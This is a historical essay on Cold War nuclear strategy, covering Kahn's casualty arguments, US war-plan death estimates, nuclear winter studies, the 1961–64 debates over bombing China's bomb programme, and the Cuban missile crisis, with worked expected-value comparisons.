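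In *On Thermonuclear War*, Kahn assumed that 180 million American deaths were too many to accept for the sake of punishing Soviet aggression in Europe, and asked how many would be acceptable. He reported putting the question to many Americans. They usually said at first that fear of a Soviet attack would never stop the United States from meeting its obligations. After about fifteen minutes of discussion, most gave a figure between 10 and 60 million, and the answers clustered towards the upper end. Kahn noticed that 60 million was about a third of the population. Nobody he considered serious thought any commitment worth the deaths of more than half.

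Kahn asked the question in conversation and did not say how many people he had asked or how he had chosen them. After fifteen minutes with a persuasive strategist who had begun from 180 million dead, 60 million may have sounded moderate. The answers are still useful evidence of how people reason about such a question. The people he asked seem to have looked for the largest loss that would leave a recognisable country, rather than asking what the freedom of Western Europe was worth. The question also covered only American deaths, although many Europeans would have died in the same war.

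Kahn's remedy was to reduce the number of Americans who would die. Arms Control Wonk's *Its only 20 million killed* (2004) quotes his view that military and civil defence together might bring casualties down from 50–100 million to 2–20 million. He thought the Russians might feel almost free to do as they liked at the higher range, but would have to be careful at the lower one. RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958) had likewise proposed that protecting civilians could save lives if war came and give the United States more freedom of action. The figure of 20 million was still in use in 1980, when the strategists Colin Gray and Keith Payne argued that a good offensive strategy and home defences could hold American casualties to about that number, which would make American threats more believable.

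Official estimates were much higher. On 20 July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, a secret committee briefed Kennedy on a hypothetical Soviet surprise attack in the autumn of 1963. According to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014), the committee estimated that 48 to 71 million Americans would be "killed outright". That many deaths would have reached or passed the limit most of Kahn's acquaintances had set, so by their own standard the promise to Europe was already hard to believe.

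A large shelter programme might have made the promise more credible, but it could also have made war more likely, because Soviet leaders could have read it as preparation for an American first strike and prepared to fire first themselves. Kahn saw this danger and wrote that American forces must not look "trigger-happy", and that the enemy should feel no more insecure than necessary. But a threat to start a nuclear war over Berlin works only if it makes the enemy feel insecure, and he had no way of telling how much insecurity would lead the Soviets to fire first.

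### What the war plans would have done

Kahn's question set a limit on American deaths. The officers who planned the war set no comparable limit on deaths in other countries.

In March 1954 about thirty officers attended a briefing at Strategic Air Command headquarters in Nebraska. New Left Review describes it from the notes of a Navy captain, William Brigham Moore. Under the plan, 735 bombers would reach the Soviet warning screen from many directions at once, then fly on to destroy airfields and cities. Moore's final impression was that virtually all of Russia would be "a smoking, radiating ruin at the end of two hours". An officer asked LeMay how this fitted with the policy of not striking first. LeMay said he was not advocating preventive war, but that if somebody pushed the United States far enough into a corner, it would not hesitate to strike first.

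The Air Force and the Navy made separate plans until 1960, when Eisenhower's government had a joint staff combine them. The Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62, was the first plan to cover all American strategic nuclear forces. It used one list of targets and about 3,400 weapons, according to *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a White House memorandum for Kennedy's military adviser. Declassified estimates in Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) are that a full attack would have killed 108 million people in the Soviet Union (half the population), 104 million in China and 2.3 million in Poland. Burr (2023) adds that even the smaller force kept on alert would have killed about 80 million Soviet citizens.

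Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, reported larger numbers. In 1961 he drafted a question that the White House sent to the Joint Chiefs of Staff in Kennedy's name, asking how many people their plans would kill in the Soviet Union and China. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* he describes the reply as a graph rising from 275 million deaths within hours to 325 million after six months, as people died of injuries and fallout. When he drafted a second question about the whole world, the Joint Chiefs added roughly 100 million deaths in Eastern Europe, up to 100 million in Western Europe from fallout, depending on the wind, and up to another 100 million in neutral countries near the Soviet bloc, such as Finland, Austria and India. He put the total killed by American weapons at about 600 million, which doesn't include deaths from Soviet retaliation.

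Historians have not found the documents that Ellsberg saw, and Burr calls the record "elusive". The declassified count for the Soviet Union and China is 212 million, in the same range as Ellsberg's 275 million. The figures for Eastern Europe are much harder to reconcile. Its Soviet-ruled countries together had about 100 million people, so Ellsberg's figure would mean that almost everyone died. The planners' figure for Poland, however, was less than a tenth of the population. The estimates may have treated fallout differently, but that is a guess. Several hundred million dead is a reasonable reading of both sources, but 600 million is much less certain.

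The plan would have killed tens of millions of Chinese people even if China had stayed out of the war. General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, objected when he heard the plan in December 1960, saying that it was not the American way. The plan would also have killed Poles, whose subjection to Moscow was one of the West's main complaints against the Soviet Union. Kahn disliked this kind of planning too, and told a group of Strategic Air Command officers that they had "wargasms" rather than war plans.

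### Assured destruction

Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, at first wanted to spare cities. He said in June 1962 that the main objective in a nuclear war should be the destruction of the enemy's forces, "not of his civilian population". Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the next war plan, adopted that autumn, aimed only 18% of American weapons at cities and industry.

By the end of 1963 McNamara preferred a different standard, which he called assured destruction. It required the United States to be able to absorb a Soviet attack and still destroy 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. With about 230 million people in the Soviet Union, this meant killing roughly 46 to 58 million. McNamara used the standard mainly to decide how many weapons to buy, and he never rewrote the war plan to match it. In 1965 the plan still aimed mostly at military targets,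 even though assured destruction was the public doctrine.

Two of McNamara's aides, Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, called the percentages his judgement, reached after careful study. Their calculations suggest how he may have arrived at them. They estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 74 million Soviet citizens, and that 800 would kill only about 22 million more, because the largest cities would already be destroyed. These diminishing returns gave McNamara a good argument for refusing to buy more missiles, but they were not evidence of what Soviet leaders would find unbearable. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, RAND's Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) had questioned whether a guaranteed 10 million Russian dead would be enough to deter Moscow, which nobody could test without a war.

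### Was it wrong to count?

Kahn answered his critics in a second book, *Thinking About the Unthinkable*. An extract from it, *In Defense of Thinking* (Kahn 1962), took up the objections that nobody should study nuclear war in detail, that only the government should do so, in secret, and that the public should not see the results. Kahn replied that nuclear war was possible whether or not people thought about it. He thought analysts needed some of the detachment of a surgeon, who is not shown pictures of the patient's children during an operation. Against secrecy, he argued that when experts disagree in a democracy, laymen have to settle the matter, and they can do so better if they know what the disagreement is about.

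Kahn's best argument for counting the dead used an imaginary device, the Doomsday Machine, which would automatically destroy the world if the Soviet Union did something forbidden. If a deterrent only has to be frightening and certain, the machine is nearly ideal. Kahn expected almost everyone to reject it because, if it failed, it would kill too many people, including those in countries with no part in the quarrel. Anyone who rejects it for that reason agrees that the number of dead matters, even in choosing a weapon meant never to be used. Kahn had found an inconsistency in people who relied on the threat of total destruction but thought it indecent to ask how many would die.

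The mathematician James Newman, reviewing Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* in *Scientific American*, called it "a moral tract on mass murder". The New York Review of Books reviewer of Kahn's 1965 book, *On Escalation*, was more careful. He accepted in the abstract Kahn's premise that a very bad peace could be worse than some nuclear wars, but thought Kahn had gone from thinking about the unthinkable to speculating on how to do it and perhaps get away with it. Kahn's biographer Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi thought Kahn was foolish to play down the scientific uncertainty in his predictions of survival. Edmund Levin, reviewing her book for the Washington Examiner, called this criticism unfair because Kahn had admitted "chilling uncertainties" and wanted the United States to promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

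Both could be right, because readers remember the numbers in Kahn's results better than the doubts he put in words. A reader who sees "20 million" dead next to "10 years" to recover can forget that recovery might as easily take fifty years or never happen.

The size of such figures largely determined whether they made leaders readier to fight. Eisenhower said privately that a report on the new war plan, which called for far more destruction than necessary, had frightened him. But the White House memorandum of September 1961 outlined a smaller American first strike, on Soviet bombers and missiles only, which might kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens at the outset. That estimate depended on almost everything going to plan. Kennedy did not order such a strike, but the low estimate made it something that officials could discuss during a crisis.

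### Fire, famine and climate

American planners left fire out of their damage estimates. They could predict blast fairly well from a weapon's yield and height, but fire also depended on the weather and on what there was to burn. Milan's *Fire excluded from U.S. nuclear death estimates* quotes Ellsberg's book *The Doomsday Machine* as saying that firestorms would reach two to five times as far as the blast damage. Ellsberg concluded that, with fire included, the attack planned in 1961 would have killed a billion people or more, a third of the world's population. He is right that fire would add greatly to the deaths, but his doubling of the death toll is a rough estimate. A firestorm that reaches twice as far as the blast covers four times the area, though the extra area usually holds fewer people.

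The planners also did not know how smoke would affect the climate. In 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, argued that soot from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cause a "nuclear winter". Others soon calculated a milder cooling, and the subject received less attention when the Cold War ended. Climate scientists returned to it after 2006 with much better models.

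They argue that bombs would set cities on fire and that some of the soot would rise into the stratosphere, too high for rain to wash it out. There it would spread around the world and dim the sun for years, and harvests would fail even in countries that had not been bombed. Lili Xia and colleagues modeled these effects in *Nature Food* in 2022. For a war between the United States and Russia, they assumed 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each and 150 million tonnes of soot. In that scenario, the weapons directly killed about 360 million people, and more than five billion had starved by the end of the second year. A war between India and Pakistan could starve more than two billion.

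These totals depend on Xia and colleagues' severe assumptions that international food trade would stop and that each country would feed as many of its people as it could while the rest died. Switching to hardier crops, or slaughtering livestock early and feeding the grain to people instead, could save many lives. The study also left out factors that would make matters worse, including shortages of fuel and fertiliser and soot damage to the ozone layer.

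Scientists disagree most about the soot. A team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a burning city in 2018 and found that little soot reached the stratosphere. They concluded that a war between India and Pakistan would have no large effect on the climate. Alan Robock, a co-author of the famine study, and his colleagues replied that the simulated city contained too little fuel and that the simulation ended too soon. A 2020 study at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, helps to explain the disagreement. In its simulations, smoke stayed low and soon washed out when fuel was sparse, but rose high enough to cool the planet for years when fuel was denser. Nobody has measured how much of a modern city would burn, so both outcomes remain possible.

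Even the worst of these results is not extinction. In the calculation by Xia and colleagues, more than a billion people would still have food, and Australia and New Zealand would do better than almost anywhere else. For everyone to die, survivors in every region would also have to fail to grow food and raise children over many years. A group of biologists wrote in 1983 that they could not exclude this, and nobody has excluded it since. But the philosopher Toby Ord, who studies threats to humanity's survival, put the chance that nuclear war would cause extinction or a permanent collapse within the next century at only about one in a thousand. That figure accounts for the chance that no war happens. Russell was right that extinction was possible, but on present evidence it is an unlikely result of nuclear war.

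### How many deaths, and whose

Kahn asked in 1962 whether it could be all right to risk half a billion or a billion people "but not three billion", which was then the world's whole population. One way to answer him is to work out from the death toll how many times worse than domination a war would be, and then check whether that number is above or below the break-even ratio.

In the earlier example, a deterrent cuts the risk of Soviet domination by 38 percentage points and adds 8 points to the risk of war, a ratio of 4.75. Suppose someone thinks domination would be as bad as 50 million deaths. This figure is invented, and people would disagree enormously about it. The last column gives the largest increase in the risk of war that would be worth accepting for the same reduction in the risk of domination.

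| Deaths in the war | Times as bad as domination | Largest increase worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 | 19 percentage points |
| 5 billion | 100 | 0.38 points |
| All 8 billion people now alive | 160 | 0.24 points |
| All 8 billion, and 800 billion who would have lived later | about 16,000 | 0.002 points |

The deterrent's 8 points are acceptable if a war would kill 100 million people, but far too many in every other row. Going from 100 million deaths to five billion changes the answer much more than going from five billion to everyone alive, unless one also counts the people who would otherwise have been born.

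The disagreement about soot therefore matters even to people who doubt that nuclear winter would happen. Suppose they think a war would most likely kill 100 million people but has a 3% chance of causing a famine that raises the total to five billion. The expected death toll is then 247 million, which is 4.9 times as bad as domination and just enough to make the deterrent not worth keeping. Someone who thought domination as bad as 500 million deaths would keep the deterrent unless they put the chance of the famine at about 46% or higher.

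The answer also depends on whose deaths are counted. Kahn's table and his question about Europe covered only Americans. In this example, a war that killed 60 million Americans would be 1.2 times as bad as domination if no other deaths counted, and the deterrent would be worth keeping. Adding Ellsberg's 600 million deaths would make the war 13 times as bad, and the deterrent would no longer be worth keeping. An American who left out foreign deaths to avoid this result would be inconsistent, because most of the people the deterrent protected from Soviet rule were also foreigners.

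Kahn knew that a war would reach people with no part in the dispute. He guessed that two-thirds of the world's people did not "feel it is their quarrel" but did "feel it is their world", and he wrote that the United States should not threaten them with near annihilation. By Ellsberg's figures, close to half of the people the American plan would have killed lived outside the Soviet Union and China. In the famine that Xia and colleagues calculated, at least nine in ten of those who starved would live outside the United States and Russia.

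## Proposals to attack China's bomb programme, 1961–1964

The American war plan of 1961 would have killed about 100 million people in China, which had no nuclear weapons. While that plan was in force, officials in Washington discussed a far smaller attack to stop China from getting them. They were applying the closing-window argument to a country that could not yet reach an American city. Many of them called such an attack pre-emption, but it would have been preventive, because nobody thought China was about to strike. President Lyndon Johnson decided against it, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, so the officials' forecasts can be compared with what happened afterwards.

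### What Kennedy feared

Mao Zedong ordered the development of a nuclear bomb in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. He thought that even a few weapons would raise China's standing, according to *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), a history based on declassified documents. President Kennedy did not know how limited these aims were. One adviser recalled that Kennedy saw a Chinese test as likely to be "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In January 1963 Kennedy told the National Security Council that the Chinese would be America's main antagonists from the late 1960s onwards.

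Mao's reported remarks about nuclear war made this worse. According to UPI's *Mao's theory on atomic bomb* (1964), he told a Yugoslav visitor in 1957 that if atomic bombs killed 300 million Chinese, many people would still be left. He had never said this publicly, but if he meant it, the threat of enormous casualties might not deter him.

Officials worried more that Beijing would gradually come to dominate Asia than that it would launch a nuclear attack. In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected a nuclear China to be more "truculent and militant" and its neighbours to feel more pressure to accommodate it. CIA analysts thought other countries would want their own bombs. State Department official George McGhee proposed encouraging India to test a bomb before China did, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused, calling it "a jungle path from which I see no exit".

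### Looking for a partner in Moscow

William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, remembered Kennedy saying that it would not be too hard to have "an anonymous airplane" take out the Chinese facilities. According to a diary entry quoted in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014), Foster himself told a White House meeting in June 1963 that Washington and Moscow together could deal with China's programme, if necessary by "an accidental drop".

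The Joint Chiefs had sent a fuller list of options that April. It included sabotage or invasion by the Chinese Nationalists, who ruled Taiwan; a blockade; a South Korean invasion of North Korea; conventional air attacks on the nuclear sites; and a tactical nuclear strike on a selected target. General LeMay, signing as acting chairman, called overt force "unrealistic". China might sign a test ban under pressure and then break it, and an American attack could lead to retaliation and a wider war. He thought the prospects would be much better if Moscow cooperated.

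McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May 1963, without success. In July Averell Harriman went to Moscow to negotiate the test ban. Kennedy instructed him to find out whether Khrushchev would act to limit or prevent Chinese nuclear development, or would "accept U.S. action aimed in this direction". Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had bombing in mind, though his wording allowed for it.

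Khrushchev was not interested. He denied that a nuclear China would threaten the Soviet Union and predicted that China would become "more restrained", arguing that those who lacked nuclear weapons shouted the loudest. He also had political reasons to refuse. A Chinese delegation had just broken off bitter talks in Moscow, and Burr and Richelson think he could not have discussed action against another communist country without damaging his position in the communist movement. Harriman came home with a test ban treaty but no agreement on China.

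Washington then turned to Taiwan. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of the Nationalist leader, proposed commando raids. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to the nuclear site at Baotou without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed landing in Cuba in 1961. Planning continued after his assassination that November, and in December the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for a conventional air attack. It needed so many sorties that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same targets.

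### Robert Johnson's two studies

In *A Chinese Communist Nuclear Detonation and Nuclear Capability* (1963), Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, examined more carefully what a Chinese bomb would change. He noted that American forces could destroy China as a modern state, while China would be unable to reach the United States for many years. He thought China was "exceedingly unlikely" to use nuclear weapons first unless the mainland came under serious attack, because doing so would invite its own destruction. He cited a RAND finding that even if China had a hundred weapons and struck first, slightly reinforced American forces in the Pacific could destroy enough of its remaining weapons to end the threat in the region.

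He added that a few exposed bombers and missiles might make China more careful, because they would give the United States a reason to attack the mainland in a crisis. He did expect China to put political pressure on its neighbours, support insurgents and try limited military probes. The United States could deal with these by reassuring its allies and keeping enough conventional forces nearby.

His second study, *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (1964), considered what an attack would achieve. At best it would put the facilities out of operation for four or five years. China could then rebuild them, and the United States would have to decide whether to attack again in worse conditions. American intelligence knew of two production sites, and Johnson doubted that even photographing the whole country would reveal every site. If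 the bombers missed a site and China went on to test a weapon, the United States would have suffered the political damage for nothing.

Johnson expected an attack to do serious political damage. Unless China had first committed major aggression, other countries would probably see an attack as dangerous and provocative, and Beijing could present it as an attempt to keep non-white nations militarily inferior. Dropping a hundred-man sabotage team from Taiwan would be easier politically, but it could damage only part of a site, and China might retaliate against Taiwan. Johnson concluded that a Chinese bomb did not matter enough to justify "great political costs or high military risks".

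The case for an attack depended heavily on how long it would delay China's bomb. Suppose, as an invented example, that a nuclear-armed China would add 0.5 percentage points to the annual probability of nuclear war. A four-year delay would then remove about 2 points of risk. If war is the only harm that counts, the attack is worthwhile only if it has less than a 2% chance of starting a comparable war. The case for attacking a rival's AI projects also depends on the value of a few years' delay.

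### The decision and the test

On 15 September 1964 Rusk, Bundy, Defense Secretary McNamara and the CIA director, John McCone, met at the State Department. They preferred to let China test a bomb rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They would consider attacking the nuclear sites if the United States and China were already fighting, and they wanted to ask Moscow once more about a joint warning or action. The president approved this the same day. Rusk already took the test for granted, and McCone (1964) recorded in *Memorandum for the Record* that Rusk said at lunch he had no use for its exact date, because he knew of no political action he would take if he had it.

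Ten days later Dobrynin told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against either superpower. President Johnson also had an election in seven weeks and was running as the candidate of peace. Burr and Richelson give more weight to his general determination to avoid a war with China, which also affected how he fought in Vietnam.

Two days after the decision, Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official who had earlier worked at RAND, presented the strongest case for an attack to an official planning group. A memorandum by Robert Komer of the White House staff, published with McCone's, records his argument. Rowen accepted that China would not suddenly turn aggressive, but said his colleagues were thinking only of the next few years. Soviet power had grown enormously in the fifteen years since the first Soviet test, he argued, and in another fifteen years China could have crude intercontinental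 missiles. India might build a bomb within a year, and China might give nuclear technology to other countries. He said a conventional air attack on the two known sites would delay China's programme by two to five years.

Robert Johnson replied that China was much further behind than the Soviet Union had been in 1949. He thought the spread of nuclear weapons was the strongest argument for attacking, but doubted that an attack would stop countries such as Israel, which had their own reasons for wanting the bomb. His superior, Walt Rostow, argued that nuclear weapons made their owners careful, and that the Soviet Union had expanded less since getting them. Others said Rowen had combined the best case for attacking with the worst case for waiting, and he agreed.

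Rowen's office went further in *China as a Nuclear Power* (7 October 1964). According to Burr's summary, the paper predicted that China would be able to destroy San Francisco, Chicago, New York and Washington by 1975, and that by 1980 Americans would have to reckon with 100 million deaths in any serious conflict with China.

The test came nine days later. In August the intelligence agencies had judged that it would not happen before the end of the year. They had also expected a plutonium bomb, but this one used enriched uranium from the plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson, relying on faulty intelligence, had described as "incomplete and possibly incompleteable". Lanzhou had been producing weapons-grade uranium since January. Baotou, where planners had imagined sending the commandos, did not contain the plutonium reactor that analysts thought they had seen there.

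A successful raid on Baotou would therefore probably not have stopped the test. By the summer of 1964, even bombing both sites might not have stopped it, because workers at a third site, Jiuquan, had made the first nuclear components in April. Johnson's warning about missed targets was right, although he had not known any of this.

### The forecasts and the record

On the day of the test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Most of Asia stayed calm, though the Nationalists on Taiwan demanded an attack. China exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1967, but its arsenal grew slowly. It had roughly 200 warheads in 1980 and not many more thirty years later. The superpowers had more than 50,000 between them in 1980. China first tested an intercontinental missile over its full range in May 1980, and for years afterwards it had only a handful that could reach the American mainland, so the Pentagon's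 forecasts for 1975 and 1980 were badly wrong.

The fear that the bomb would spread was better founded. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, partly because of China, and Pakistan followed India. Burr writes in *The United States, China, and the Bomb* that, as far as anyone can determine, nobody in 1964 foresaw that China would supply nuclear technology. Komer's memorandum shows that Rowen did foresee it, and China later gave Pakistan substantial help. But Japan never built a bomb, and Washington made Taiwan abandon a secret programme. China's 1964 test also pushed the United States to take the problem more seriously. According to Gavin (2020) in *How Dangerous?*, a committee that President Johnson appointed after the test changed US policy in a way that prepared for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

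Robert Johnson was mostly right about Chinese behaviour. China sent hundreds of thousands of support troops to North Vietnam after 1965 but avoided open war with the United States, whose forces it had fought directly in Korea before it had the bomb. But it still took some risks. In October 1966 it fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead across its own territory to test the two together, and in 1979 it invaded Vietnam, a Soviet ally, for about a month.

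The border conflict with the Soviet Union is the hardest event to reconcile with the view that the bomb made China careful. On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed island in the Ussuri river and killed about thirty men. Most historians now think Beijing planned the ambush, probably to warn Moscow off. More fighting followed that month and again in August.

On 18 August a Soviet embassy official, Boris Davydov, asked a State Department officer over lunch in Washington what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. This was much the same question that Harriman had taken to Khrushchev. Soviet diplomats had also sounded out communist governments in Europe, as the CIA director told reporters later that month. President Richard Nixon had already told his advisers that letting China be crushed would be against American interests.

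The Soviet Union did not attack. Its premier met his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport on 11 September, and border talks began in October. Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow ever intended to strike. The soundings may have been meant to frighten China into negotiating. China's few dozen weapons may have helped to deter an attack, but so may the prospect of a long land war and uncertainty about how the United States would react.

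Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972, and the United States and China began to cooperate against the Soviet Union. Kennedy had expected China to be the main antagonist by then. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a State Department official, had suggested in October 1963 that a modest Chinese force able to threaten the Soviet Union, but not the United States, might serve American interests. If the United States had bombed Lanzhou in 1964, the opening to China would surely have been harder. Bundy had worried that attacks on the mainland could drive China back towards Moscow.

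### China's present build-up

Burr and Richelson write that an attack would "undoubtedly have done far more harm than good". They are probably right, but the peaceful outcome doesn't prove it, because nobody knows what would have followed an attack. Robert Johnson himself thought China might keep quiet about a successful raid. China's restraint also doesn't show that the next government to build a bomb will behave the same way.

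The larger doubt is that China's conduct while it was weak is limited evidence of what it would do with a large arsenal, for example in a war over Taiwan. The US Defense Department estimated that China had a number of warheads in the low 200s in 2020 and more than 600 by the middle of 2024, and it expects more than 1,000 by 2030. China has also built about 300 new missile silos. Rowen's fear of long-term growth now looks much more reasonable than it did in 1980, though he was wrong about the timing by some forty years. Johnson had based his forecast on American superiority and had warned that looking more than five to ten years ahead was "most hazardous".

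China's nuclear build-up does little to strengthen the case for attacking in 1964. Delaying the programme by four or five years in the 1960s would hardly have affected how many warheads China will have in 2030. To prevent today's arsenal by force, the United States would have had to keep attacking for decades or overthrow the Chinese government. An early attack might also have persuaded China to build a large arsenal much sooner.

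## The Cuban missile crisis and the false alarms

Two years before Johnson decided not to bomb China's nuclear sites, most of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb Soviet missiles in Cuba. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October 1962, and Kennedy saw the evidence two days later. The missiles being installed could reach Washington, and others with a longer range were on their way by sea. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles.

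### Kennedy's choice

According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023), Khrushchev mainly wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion and to narrow the American lead in missiles. Only a few dozen missiles on Soviet soil could hit the United States. The Cuban bases would have doubled or tripled the number of warheads that could reach the country, but the United States would still have been far ahead. In Arms Control Today's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002), McNamara recalled thinking that the missiles did not change the nuclear balance at all, though few of his colleagues agreed.

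Accepting the missiles would therefore not have put any new country under Soviet rule. But Kennedy had warned in September that "the gravest issues" would arise if such weapons appeared in Cuba. If he then did nothing, Khrushchev might conclude that American promises to defend West Berlin were empty too. Attacking Cuba could also endanger Berlin. In an 18 October exchange reprinted by History News Network, officials expected Soviet forces to overrun the city in response, and General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the next step would be general war. Kennedy called a nuclear exchange "the final failure". *JFK vs. Curtis LeMay* (2023), an extract from Greg Mitchell's book on the Berlin tunnels, describes him putting the same dilemma to the Joint Chiefs the next day.

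Kennedy at first agreed that the missiles would have to be bombed, Time (2020) reports. The Joint Chiefs wanted a large attack and preferred doing nothing to hitting only the missiles, according to University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. When Kennedy turned towards a blockade, General LeMay, by then the Air Force chief of staff, told him it would lead to war and compared it to appeasing Hitler at Munich (transcribed in Naftali and Zelikow, *The Presidential Recordings*, 2001).

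On 21 October Kennedy asked the general who would have led the air strike whether it could destroy every missile. The plan called for 1,080 sorties on the first day, but the general expected to destroy only 90 to 95 percent of the missiles. That would have left two to four of the 36 medium-range missiles the Soviets sent. Kennedy announced a blockade the next evening. It could not remove the missiles already in Cuba, but it gave Khrushchev time to reconsider, and Kennedy could still order the air strike later.

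*The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith 2003) reports that Gallup polled Americans within hours of Kennedy's speech, and that 84% of those who had heard it approved of the blockade. In September only 10% of Americans had wanted to invade Cuba, bomb it or take similar action. The September result is compatible with Gallup's finding a year earlier that most Americans preferred nuclear war to communist rule, because few people with that preference wanted to risk war to remove a communist government from one island.

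### The invasion and the hidden warheads

By 27 October the missile sites were nearly ready. The Joint Chiefs recommended an air strike on the 29th and an invasion a week later, and McNamara recalled that most of the civilian advisers agreed. Morgan believes Kennedy would have ordered an attack if he had not reached a settlement.

The planners did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had about a hundred tactical nuclear warheads for use against an invasion. On 26 October, the CIA director showed Kennedy a photograph of a short-range rocket and pointed out that it could carry a nuclear warhead, but nobody followed up. The National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) records that American intelligence never detected the warheads during their eight weeks on the island. McNamara learned of them from a Soviet general in 1992. Soviet troops had also placed three nuclear cruise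 missiles within range of the American base at Guantánamo.

Historians disagree about whether Soviet officers would have used these weapons. Morgan thinks it likely because four Soviet regiments would have faced a much larger invasion force. The warheads also had no locks, so a lieutenant with a few technicians could have launched a cruise missile. Radchenko (2025), in *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, is more doubtful. On 22 October Moscow forbade the commander, General Issa Pliyev, to use any nuclear weapon without its permission. The claim that he had been free to do so earlier depends on an unsigned order that nobody sent. Nikolai Beloborodov, the officer in charge of the warheads, later wrote that only tactical nuclear weapons could have repelled a massive assault, but also that using them would have been "the beginning of the end".

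Radchenko is probably right about Pliyev's orders, but Soviet officers in Cuba had already disobeyed another order from Moscow. Khrushchev had forbidden his forces to fire on U-2s, yet on 27 October officers who expected an invasion at any moment shot one down and killed its pilot. They did this before any fighting had started, so it would have been rash to count on every officer obeying a stricter order under bombardment.

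### The submarine B-59

Four Soviet submarines had also reached the area, each with one nuclear torpedo. American ships hunted them with sonar and dropped small explosive charges as a signal to surface. Washington had explained the signals to Moscow, but the explanation apparently never reached the captains. Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, recalled in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, a 1997 talk, that the temperature inside reached 50°C and sailors fainted. He was aboard B-59, which had to surface on the night of 27 October because its batteries were empty.

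Witnesses disagree about what happened next, including whether the submarine was still under water. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team, gave his account to the journalist Mozgovoi (2002) in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*. He said that the submarine was still submerged when the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted that "we will die, but we will sink them all", and that Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface.

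National Security Archive (2022) gives a later version from the captain of one of the other submarines. In this account, B-59 had already surfaced when an American aircraft dazzled Savitsky with searchlights and fired past the boat. He thought war had begun and called for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer was blocking the ladder, which gave Arkhipov time to see that the Americans were not attacking and to calm Savitsky down. The order never reached the torpedo officer. In his own talk, Arkhipov mentioned neither an order to use the torpedo nor his part in stopping one, and said the captain had been too dazzled to give any orders.

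The popular story began at a 2002 conference in Havana, where the National Security Archive's director said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world" (Lawrence Journal-World, *Papers*). In the usual version, three officers had to agree to fire and only Arkhipov refused. National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* repeats this version but warns that the details are controversial. Neither of the accounts above describes such a vote. Voorhees (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea*, compared nine published versions and concluded that nobody deserves to be called the man who saved the world. Radchenko agrees with another historian that the chance of nuclear war from Savitsky's actions was "exceedingly small".

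The contradictions give good reason to doubt the vote but less reason to doubt the danger, because in both detailed accounts an exhausted captain threatens to fire. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded that conditions at sea might have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once, and that American forces did not know this.

### The missiles in Turkey

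On 26 October Khrushchev offered to withdraw his missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. A second letter the next morning also demanded that the Americans remove their fifteen Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Most of Kennedy's advisers wanted to answer only the first letter. Kennedy kept returning to the idea of trading away the Jupiters, because they were obsolete and Khrushchev could present their removal as a success.

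That evening Kennedy sent his brother Robert to tell the Soviet ambassador privately that the Jupiters would be gone within four or five months, and that the United States needed an answer within a day. Kennedy also chose not to retaliate for the downing of the U-2, though he had earlier said he would. Khrushchev was just as anxious to end the crisis. His officers had shot down the plane without permission, and Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, was urging him to launch a full nuclear strike if the Americans invaded. Khrushchev accepted Kennedy's terms the next day.

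Kennedy risked catastrophe to deny his rival a moderate gain, then gave up fifteen missiles of little military use to reduce that risk. He later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. Suppose that refusing the trade would have made a general war just one percentage point more likely, and that such a war would have killed 100 million people. Refusing would then have added a million expected deaths.

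The best argument for refusing the trade was that a concession made under threat invites further threats, and that Turkey and other allies would feel betrayed. Kennedy dealt with this by keeping the trade secret. But the secrecy meant that for about 25 years most people believed Khrushchev had backed down because of American firmness alone, and could draw the wrong lesson for later crises.

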